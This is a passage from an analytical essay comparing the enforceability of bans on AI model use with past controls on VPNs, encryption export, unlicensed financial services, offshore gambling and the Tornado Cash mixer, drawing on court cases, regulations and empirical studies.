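Censorship and safety rules have different measures of success. A censor can be satisfied if 90% of the population never sees a forbidden newspaper, and inconvenience may achieve that. Stopping 90% of users would also be a good result for a ban on a model that gives unreliable medical advice, because each person who stops using it is one fewer at risk. It would be a poor result for a ban on a model that can plan cyberattacks, because the remaining 10% would include the people with the largest b, and needing a VPN subscription would not deter them.

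A ban on a new AI model that few people have tried, and that has a decent lawful substitute, should meet much less resistance than a ban on one that companies have already built into their products. The students in Chen and Yang's study had grown up without foreign news and mostly did not miss it, whereas Russians had years of photographs and contacts on Instagram. American companies' use of Qwen is now closer to Russians' use of Instagram.

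People may also obey safety rules more willingly than censorship. A Russian who opens YouTube through a VPN usually sees nothing wrong with doing so, and neither do the friends who helped set up the VPN. A hospital that learns of a backdoor in its software has its own reasons to remove it. But this willingness depends on whether the danger is real and whether the public can check the evidence. If a government calls a rule a safety measure when it mainly protects domestic companies, people will probably evade it, much as Russians evade the block on Instagram.

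Regulators also have fewer chances to detect a VPN used to download an open-weight model than one used to read a blocked newspaper. The newspaper's reader needs the VPN every day, but the model has to be downloaded only once. At 100 megabits per second, a 60-gigabyte model takes about 80 minutes to download, and the user can then delete the VPN.

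## Controls on encryption software

VPNs rely on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but did not restrict its use within the country. France also restricted use, so a French citizen could break the law by encrypting an email to a friend.

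### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For most of history, cryptography, the science of secret writing, belonged to governments. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes two conflicting American interests. The government wanted strong codes for its own secrets, but it also gathered intelligence by reading other people's messages and would learn less if everyone encrypted them.

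Encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which also cover guns, tanks and warplanes. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 1999) gives encryption's military applications as one justification. Exporters generally needed government approval for each transaction, according to the National Research Council. Showing controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export.

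The Clinton administration stated in its *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* that it sought no law to "prohibit or in any way restrict" the domestic use of cryptography. In late 1996 it moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but exporters of strong encryption still generally needed a licence.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

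Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in June 1991. PGP uses public-key cryptography, in which each person has two keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keep the other secret to decrypt those messages. Before mathematicians developed this method in the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key in advance, and governments sent keys by courier.

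In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit, Zimmermann explained why he released PGP when he did. A 1991 Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that, had it become binding law, would have forced manufacturers to build "trap doors" into secure communications equipment so that the government could read any message. Zimmermann wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it could become illegal to use, and he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely.

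Somebody posted the program on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and copies soon reached other countries. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. In November 1994 its officers detained him at an airport near Washington and questioned him without a lawyer. Arthur reported in *The Independent* that unlicensed export carried a maximum penalty of 51 months in prison.

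In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and refused to explain why. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested several possible reasons. Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the prosecutors might have feared that a judge would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or would strike down the export law. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and would probably lead to prosecution.

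The case shows that a severe penalty achieves little once the software is public. The three-year investigation was itself a punishment, even though most of the defence lawyers worked for free, and it may have frightened other programmers. But it did not remove PGP from foreign computers. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International, were by then using it to protect people abroad. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the law unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide.

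### Exporting a program as a book

The export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. The government had let a printed book containing encryption source code (the instructions as a programmer writes them) leave the country. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the government classified the disk as a defence article.

In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read. The publisher had asked the State Department in January to confirm that export rules did not apply, but got no answer. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency could not agree on a reply.

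In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen in Germany, described rebuilding PGP by scanning a book of its source code. The book's foreword warned that it might not be exportable, but international distributors seemed to ignore the warning.

Volunteers repeated the exercise on a larger scale for PGP 5.0 in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that they bought the code in the United States as 12 volumes with 6,000 pages and took them to Norway to scan. The scanned code was on a University of Oslo website by August. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) noted some doubt about whether any court had approved this method, but PGP's owner at the time, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., could cite a Commerce Department rule that expressly exempted printed encryption source code.

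Only a few volunteers therefore had to make the effort of getting around the restriction (c in the deterrence formula). They proofread thousands of pages of code once, and everyone else could download the result for free.

### France's licences for users

French law had long treated encryption equipment as war material. A law of December 1990 gave civilians a way to use it, but they needed prior authorisation from the prime minister's services for any encryption that kept a message secret. For software that only proved who had sent a message, or that nobody had altered it, a declaration was enough. France then relaxed the rules for users in stages:

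| Date | What users could do without their own authorisation |
|---|---|
| July 1996 | Use software that only authenticates messages, or encrypt with keys held by an approved third party who could give them to the authorities |
| Early 1998 | Use weak encryption, with keys of up to 40 bits (the decrees for the third-party scheme also appeared at this time) |
| March 1999 | Use keys of up to 128 bits, if the supplier had declared the product or an individual used it privately |
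| June 2004 | Use any encryption |

In France, rules on supplying and importing encryption outlasted the rules on using it. The authorities had focused on suppliers from the start, and there is no well-known case of a court punishing someone merely for encrypting private email with PGP.

The authorities could easily have identified some PGP users by intercepting their email, because a message encrypted with PGP normally begins with a line naming the program. But a systematic search would have meant monitoring everybody's email, and it would have missed files that people encrypted and kept at home. Most of the users it found would have been protecting harmless material, such as business plans.

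In January 1999, the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said the government was dropping the policy because the 1996 law severely restricted the use of encryption without enabling the authorities to fight criminals who used it to hide. French companies also needed strong encryption to trade online and protect themselves against espionage. The permission process caused delay and paperwork for businesses that followed it but did not stop criminals from downloading PGP.

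France still regulated users to some extent. In November 2001 it became a crime to refuse to give the judicial authorities the key to encryption that someone may have used to prepare or commit an offence. This rule intrudes far less on the general public because investigators apply it only once they suspect a crime. A similar rule could replace a licence for AI users. A court could require a suspect to unlock a computer and show which model it contains, and other people who run models would not have to register.

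### Bernstein and Junger on code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. Zimmermann's statement was evidence in the case.

A federal judge in California ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the First Amendment protects it. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion to forbid publication in advance, with no firm deadline and no effective court review.

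In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so later courts do not have to follow that opinion. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

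Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but needed a licence for the electronic version. He lost in the lower court, which considered the code's function more important than anything it expressed. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate what the code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Because the export rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

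*Junger* is therefore the stronger precedent, although people cite *Bernstein* more often for the claim that code is speech. Neither court considered model weights. A programmer can learn the author's method by reading source code, but nobody can read 100 billion weights that way, and an automated process sets their values. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and that publishing them communicates a scientific result. Even if a court agreed, the government could still argue under *Junger* that it was regulating what the model does. Users of a foreign model could separately argue that they have a right to receive information.

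### Export-grade encryption

American software companies could export encryption much more easily if they made it weak. They typically limited the secret key to 40 bits, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take about 10²² years. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

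Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and foreigners one with weak encryption, so websites that wanted foreign customers had to accept both kinds. When the rules changed in 2000, many websites and programs kept the code for weak encryption, and hardly anyone thought about it for the next 15 years.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which works on connections between a website that still supports export-grade encryption and a browser with a particular flaw. The attacker needs a position between the two, for example on a café's wireless network:

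1. The browser asks the website for strong encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request, so that the website receives a request for the export version.
3. The website answers with a weak 512-bit public key, which the flawed browser accepts although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker works out the matching private key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and many websites used the same key for a long time. When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of web servers with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, including the one hosting the National Security Agency's public website. In May another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

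The weak versions of encryption software were meant to make foreigners' messages easier to read, but they eventually exposed Americans too, because both groups used the same websites. Users remained exposed after the policy ended because no agency was responsible for removing the weak code.

### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) applied export law directly to AI models. Like the encryption rules, and unlike the Hawley bill's import ban, it restricted exports. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence. The Commerce Department would normally have refused one, except for close US allies and companies based there. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

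The bureau controlled the weights of more powerful models mainly because, as with PGP, it is difficult to stop them spreading once they reach the wrong hands. It did not control less powerful models because their weights were already in use around the world.

Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau judged that the best ones were less powerful than the best closed models, and that for now their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal weights when better ones were free to download. A Chinese developer could thus have loosened the American rule by publishing a better open model, though this would have exempted only closed models that no longer needed protection.

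The rule imposed no new restriction on foreigners who used a model only through an app or a programming interface. The bureau wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure data centres.

Companies never had to comply with the control on model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the regulation of 19 November 2026 on remote access to chips formally removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster.

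### Using a Huawei chip

On the same day in May 2025, the department warned people about using certain Chinese chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The bureau presumes that someone broke American export law in designing or making them, because such chips probably depend on American software or machinery. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of such a violation to buy, store, use or service the item involved.

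The offence is similar to receiving stolen goods, and unusually close to a penalty for using a noncompliant model. The user commits it by knowingly using a chip that is the product of somebody else's violation. The department made it harder for companies to claim ignorance by publishing a list. Under the guidance, companies should ask the supplier for proof that the chip had the necessary licences, and there is an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities.

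The warning applies to companies in the United States and abroad, and the penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, it amounts to a ban on use by both Americans and foreigners. American officials can't inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and a Chinese company that has already lost access to American technology has little left to lose. A bank with offices in New York and Shanghai has much more reason to comply. But China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped to carry out the American measure might break Chinese law, so the bank could face penalties from either government.

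The guidance covers the chips, not the models trained on them. Someone who downloads a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips and runs it on an Nvidia card is not using a Huawei chip. It is less clear whether someone who queries a chatbot running on Ascend chips is "using" them, but that person would rarely know which chips it runs on.

### The order to keep foreigners off two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for everyone.

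Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality, so it can't distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their AI users' nationality. A consumer service could have to ask hundreds of millions of people for a passport to do this.

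The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic replied that, in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the department did not publish its evidence.

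Mayer Brown describes the legal basis as new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if the foreigner receives no code or controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends companies private letters about particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to exclude all foreigners. The department's discretion here was at least as wide as the discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

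On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the order. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The order barred users by nationality but placed the legal duty on the provider, which is why it took effect within hours.

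### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Open-weight models resemble PGP in that nobody can recall the copies after publication. Printing a large model as a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would be impractical, and it is unnecessary because people can share the file directly over the internet. At 3,000 characters a page, a 60-gigabyte model would fill about 40 million pages, or 80,000 volumes the size of PGP's.

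Encryption software is much easier to produce than an advanced AI model. Zimmermann wrote PGP from published mathematics, and a competent programmer abroad could have written something similar without seeing his code. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. A government that keeps those weights from leaking can therefore delay its rivals for a while, which the encryption rules could hardly do. Controls on chips can lengthen the delay, although Chinese developers have still produced capable open models.

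Hosting also lets governments cut off access to software through the host, a power they lacked in the 1990s. PGP ran on ordinary home computers, so nobody could switch it off, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in one evening. Many users of the largest open models also depend on a host, because those models need more computing power than most people own. Smaller models can run on home computers, as PGP did, and they keep getting better.

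Export-grade encryption suggests a further risk, though the parallel is looser. If only approved American organisations can use the best model for finding software flaws, foreign hospitals and volunteer programmers would have to use weaker tools. American companies run much of the same software, so missed flaws would leave them vulnerable too.

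## Unlicensed financial services and the Tornado Cash sanctions

Financial law mostly places duties on the provider instead of the user, as did the order that kept foreigners off two Claude models. A company that sells investments without a licence commits an offence, but its customers usually do not, and they can often demand their money back. Governments that could not reach a foreign firm have tried blocking payments to it or making customers report their accounts. American sanctions on Tornado Cash went further and made it illegal for Americans to use the software.

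### How British law treats an unlicensed firm and its customers

In the UK, nobody may carry on a regulated financial activity as a business without authorisation or an exemption. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*. The offence applies to whoever runs the business, not to a person who buys an investment from it.

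Section 26 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* also bars the firm from enforcing the agreement against the customer, who can recover any money paid and compensation for losing the use of it. For example, a customer who paid an unlicensed firm £5,000 for an investment now worth £3,000 can return the investment and reclaim the £5,000, plus lost interest. If the investment has risen to £8,000 instead, the customer can keep it.

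A court can let the firm keep the money if that is just and equitable, and must consider whether the firm reasonably believed it didn't need a licence. A separate rule for bank deposits lets a customer who can't withdraw the money promptly ask a court to order its return.

These rights give customers a reason to report unlicensed firms, which raises the detection probability, p. If customers could also be fined, they would incriminate themselves by complaining. The rights do little against a foreign fraudster who has disappeared with the money, so the FCA also warns the public. It issued 2,329 alerts in 2025, about two thirds of them on unauthorised crypto businesses and promotions, according to its *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026). In the last year of its 2022–2025 strategy, the FCA also acted against social media personalities who promoted investments illegally.

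Section 27 of the Act is closer to a penalty for using a noncompliant supplier. If a licensed firm makes a deal because of something an unlicensed intermediary said or did, the firm may be unable to enforce it. Birkett Long's *Timeshare credit agreements worth £47m may be unenforceable* describes a bank that made more than 1,400 loans to timeshare buyers through an unlicensed broker. The bank said it had not meant to break the rule, and the FCA retrospectively approved the loans. Borrowers can challenge such approvals before a tribunal.

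Lawmakers could adapt both rules to AI. A hospital that bought a service built on an unlicensed model could stop paying and reclaim its fees, and a bank that used an unlicensed model to sell loans could lose the right to collect on them. The second rule would give banks a strong reason to check their suppliers, and nobody would have to search a computer. Neither rule would affect a person who downloads a model for free, because there is no payment to recover or contract to cancel.

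### Customers who approach a foreign firm themselves

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) allows only authorised firms to provide crypto services in the EU, and a firm without a registered office there can't get the main licence. The one exception, which lawyers call reverse solicitation, lets a foreign firm serve an EU customer without a licence if the customer approaches it entirely on their own initiative. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final Report On the guidelines on reverse solicitation* (2024) explains that Europeans should remain free to use foreign firms that have not solicited them.

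Firms have a reason to pretend that every customer came uninvited. EU law on ordinary investments has a similar exception, and some firms began using it in questionable ways after the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. CMS's *ESMA observes questionable reverse solicitation practices after Brexit* describes firms that used their terms of business, or pop-up boxes marked "I agree", to have customers declare that every transaction was their own idea. ESMA considers that such a declaration doesn't make a transaction the customer's own idea.

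For crypto services, ESMA defines solicitation broadly. It can include banner advertisements, general brand promotion, and posts by influencers acting for the firm, even without a written contract. Most respondents to ESMA's consultation called this too restrictive, and many said it would leave almost nothing of the exception. ESMA replied that it did not mean to cover advertising not intended for Europeans. A Latin American exchange does not solicit Spaniards merely by having a website in Spanish, but it may do so if it optimizes the site to appear in searches made from Spain.

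Maples' *ESMA Reverse Solicitation Guidance MiCA* advises foreign firms to keep detailed records proving that each customer made the first contact. National regulators also look for evidence themselves, for example by analysing whether a firm targets particular countries online, according to RegAlert (2025). These checks all concern the firm's conduct, and a customer who is tricked by a pop-up box has broken no rule.

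An exception like this would work badly for open-weight models. A Chinese developer that puts a model on a public repository, with a page in English, hardly needs to solicit anyone, because programmers go looking for it. A law on foreign models that exempted uses initiated by the customer would exempt most downloads. The exception makes more sense for a hosted chatbot, because its provider has to attract subscribers and its advertisements are evidence of solicitation.

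### Blocking payments to offshore gambling sites

In the early 2000s, millions of Americans gambled on websites run from places such as Gibraltar, Antigua and Costa Rica. Congress responded with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a gambling business to knowingly accept payments for unlawful online bets. The Act also requires payment companies to have procedures to identify and block such payments. It does not punish bettors. Washington State made online gambling a felony for players in 2006, but there is no well-known case of anyone being prosecuted merely for playing.

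When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank sends the customer's bank a code for the seller's type of business. Gambling has its own code, so the customer's bank can block any payment with that code without knowing who the customer is betting on or whether the website is legal where it operates.

The law had a large, immediate effect on companies with something to lose. When Congress passed the bill, PartyGaming, the London-listed owner of the biggest poker site, lost more than half its market value in a day. It stopped taking American customers as soon as the president signed the bill in October 2006. Privately owned rivals, notably PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed in the market and took many of its customers.

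The poker sites had to get around the codes to get paid. In April 2011 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged 11 people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and a third site, and seized the sites' internet addresses. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised gambling payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. PokerStars left the American market and in 2012 agreed to pay $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to prosecutors, Full Tilt owed players worldwide about $390 million but had only about $60 million in the bank. Many of its American customers waited until 2014 or later to get their money back.

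Blocking payments did not end offshore gambling. Other sites replaced those that left, and many now accept cryptocurrency, which does not pass through a card network. The American Gaming Association estimated in 2022 that Americans bet about $64 billion a year on sports with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. The association represents licensed casinos, which benefit from a high estimate, but even half that amount would be a large market. Blocking also affected lawful gambling, as some banks kept refusing payments to online casinos in New Jersey after the state licensed them in 2013.

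Blocking payments could work reasonably well against a foreign chatbot that sells subscriptions, at least for customers who would rather switch to a legal rival than buy cryptocurrency. It can't stop the use of free models, such as the Chinese ones that Airbnb and DoorDash use, because there is no payment for a bank to block.

### Reporting foreign accounts

US law allows Americans to have bank accounts abroad, but anyone whose foreign accounts held more than $10,000 in total at any time during a year must file a report with the Treasury. The civil penalty for deliberately failing to file can reach half the account's balance or $100,000 (before adjustment for inflation), whichever is greater.

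Such a penalty should be a strong deterrent. Suppose someone hides $1 million in an account that earns 5% interest and avoids 30% tax on the interest, gaining $15,000 a year. With a penalty of $500,000, the deterrence formula requires p to be 15,000 / 500,000 = 3% a year. For decades p was far lower, because Swiss banks kept their customers' names secret.

That changed in 2009, when the bank UBS admitted helping Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $780 million. It later handed over details of about 4,450 accounts. The Internal Revenue Service also offered reduced penalties to people who came forward. Using American tax records, Niels Johannesen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Reported income rose by $2 to 4 billion a year and tax revenue by $0.6 to 1.2 billion. Most of these people began reporting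 their accounts without entering the disclosure programme or admitting past violations.

Congress then passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), which made foreign banks report their American customers. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends. Few international banks could afford that, so most agreed to report. The Internal Revenue Service can compare a taxpayer's own report with the bank's, so a person who hides an account can no longer count on the bank to keep it secret.

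Collecting reports is easier than using them. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the Internal Revenue Service had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA but was not prepared to enforce it. Meanwhile, some foreign banks turned away American customers, including people who had lived abroad since childhood and owed no American tax.

There is also evidence of displacement. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle found in 2020 that investment flowing into American shares from tax havens fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion after FATCA, which is consistent with Americans secretly investing less at home through foreign accounts. But they found signs of more investment in houses and art, which banks do not report, and of more people giving up American citizenship. The figures are national totals, so they can't show how much of the hidden money moved into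 houses and how much its owners declared.

A government could similarly ask businesses to report which foreign models they use and require hosts to report the same information. Comparing the two sets of reports would expose many false statements without revealing any prompts. This wouldn't work for private copies of a model, since no second party would know about them. And few AI developers depend on a foreign government as heavily as banks depend on dollar payments.

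### How Tornado Cash hid payments

Cryptocurrency is often easy to trace, even though it appears anonymous. The Ethereum network, whose currency is called ether, records every transaction in a public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone can see, for example, that one address sent 5 ether to another. The ledger doesn't include the owners' names, but someone who learns who owns an address can follow that person's payments for years.

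Tornado Cash was a mixer, a service that hides the connection between the sender and the recipient. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, the court opinion that later went against the sanctions, explains how it worked:

1. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a shared pool and receives a password.
2. Other people put the same amount into the pool.
3. The user later enters the password and withdraws 100 ether to a new address.

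If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from. If it holds only one, the observer knows the source. A user who paid the network's fee for a withdrawal from an old address might reveal the connection between the deposit and the withdrawal, so intermediaries called relayers could pay the fee instead.

Programs called smart contracts ran the pools automatically. The developers could still change the pools when they launched the mixer in 2019, but they gave up that power in 2020 in an online ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became impossible to alter or delete and would keep running as long as Ethereum did.

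People had lawful reasons to use the mixer. Willett describes a man who donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him, and another who found that somebody had linked his crypto activity to his home address. But thieves used it too. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion seems to be roughly all the money that had passed through the mixer, while Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted at least $1.5 billion in criminal proceeds.

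### What the sanctions prohibited

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list. Americans and anyone in the United States then needed a licence for any transaction with it, whatever the purpose. Someone using it to donate to Ukraine therefore risked a penalty as much as a money launderer did. Sanctions law also allows civil penalties without proof that a person knew of the violation.

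The ban's scope was unclear. GitHub removed the program's code and suspended two contributors' accounts, according to EFF (2023), an American digital rights group. Matthew Green, a computer science professor, could no longer use GitHub's copy to teach students about privacy technology. After five weeks the Treasury explained that people could copy, publish and discuss the code, and that the ban covered only transactions. EFF welcomed this but complained that programmers still did not know whether they could reuse the code in another project.

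According to Willkie (2022), Americans who already had money in a pool had to apply for a licence to withdraw it legally, and the Treasury said it would generally grant one if the transaction involved nothing else illegal. Applying meant telling the government about a payment they had tried to keep private.

The sanctions could even apply to people who had done nothing. Pranksters sent small amounts from the mixer to the public addresses of well-known people, who had no way to refuse them. No BS Bitcoin's *US Treasury OFAC Releases Clarifications on Tornado Cash Sanctions* reproduces the Treasury's response that the rules technically applied, but that it would not prioritize enforcing the reporting duties in such cases. A strict ban on AI models could similarly apply to a business whose supplier adds a banned model to a software update without telling it. Limiting the ban to users who knew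 about the model would avoid this.

### How many people stopped using it

Because the blockchain is public, researchers could measure the effect on use directly. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined transactions from January 2020 to December 2023. The weekly averages fell sharply:

| | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
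|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Total transactions fell by 72% and stayed low. Nothing suggests users expected the sanctions. The value of Tornado Cash's token, which lets holders vote on optional features, peaked the day before the announcement and dropped by about 60% within days.

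Fear of penalties is only one possible explanation for the decline. The mixer's main websites went offline, so ordinary users lost the easy way to reach the pools, and some large exchanges blocked payments connected with it. In the terms used for VPNs, both p and c, the cost of getting round a restriction, rose. The study also doesn't compare the mixer with a similar one that escaped sanctions, so other changes in the crypto market may account for part of the decline. Nor can its data be used to separate Americans from foreigners, most of whom were free to continue, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how many Americans obeyed.

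After a wave of withdrawals, deposits built up again, and three of the four pools held more on average than before the sanctions. The average in the pool for deposits of 100 ether, which held by far the most money, fell by about 4,300 ether, while the averages in the other three rose by a total of about 2,400. The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery because the earlier average includes 2020, when the mixer was new and the pools were small. Still, people who used the smaller pools could hide among many deposits.

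### How the network's intermediaries responded

No one could switch Tornado Cash off, but each payment needed someone to add it to the blockchain. Ethereum collects transactions into blocks. Companies called builders choose which transactions go into a block, and a randomly selected participant, called the proposer, picks one of the builders' blocks. Proposers can't see what is in a block before choosing it, but they know who built it, so they can avoid builders that accept payments from Tornado Cash.

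For the first year of the sanctions, most large builders kept accepting Tornado Cash payments. The Treasury had not said clearly whether putting a payment in a block was a violation, and six users of the mixer were challenging the sanctions in court. On 17 August 2023, a federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, and the ruling made builders act on the legal threat. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks no longer included Tornado Cash payments, according to Brownworth and colleagues.

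From then on almost all the mixer's payments in blocks by major builders went through one company, Titan Builder, which had built 10.6% of all blocks since it started that February. The researchers conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. For a user, though, one willing builder was enough. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if only a builder with 10.6% of the blocks accepts a payment, the average wait is

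12 seconds / 0.106 ≈ 113 seconds

or just under two minutes. A thief moving millions can wait two minutes.

Proposers changed much less than builders. The two largest, which together proposed 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with the mixer's payments throughout, while some others never did. Proposers who accepted these blocks don't seem to have done so for the money, because the blocks paid lower fees on average, by up to 23%. The researchers attribute the choice to philosophical reasons, but acknowledge that some companies may have believed they were acting legally. The operators of the roughly 7,500 computers that store copies of the blockchain made no visible effort to reject the payments.

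### The Fifth Circuit ruling and the delisting

The six users appealed, and on 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, ruled unanimously for them. The Treasury had relied mainly on IEEPA, a 1977 emergency powers law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit (2024) held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can normally control a thing and keep others from using it, and nobody could do either with these contracts after the 2020 ceremony.

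The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts that offered a service to anyone who made a deposit, much as a vending machine offers a drink. The judges answered that a vending machine has an owner, who can refill, unplug or remove it, and that a contract needs a second party. The Treasury also called the programs services, but the judges saw them as tools that people use to provide a service.

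The court also noted that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. It accepted that the law had a gap and said Congress would have to fill it. The decision did not cover contracts that somebody can still change. It also did not settle any free speech questions, because the users had dropped their constitutional arguments on appeal.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions instead of asking the Supreme Court to review the decision, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the Texas court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury argued that the lawsuit was moot. The users still wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, and in April the judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

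The mixer's developers still faced sanctions or prosecution. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* says that one of them, the Russian Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* explains that the ruling did little to limit criminal prosecution. A Dutch court had already sentenced a second developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted a third, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

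By contrast, there is no well-known case of the United States fining or prosecuting an ordinary user merely for mixing lawful money during the 31 months of sanctions.

### How a downloaded model differs

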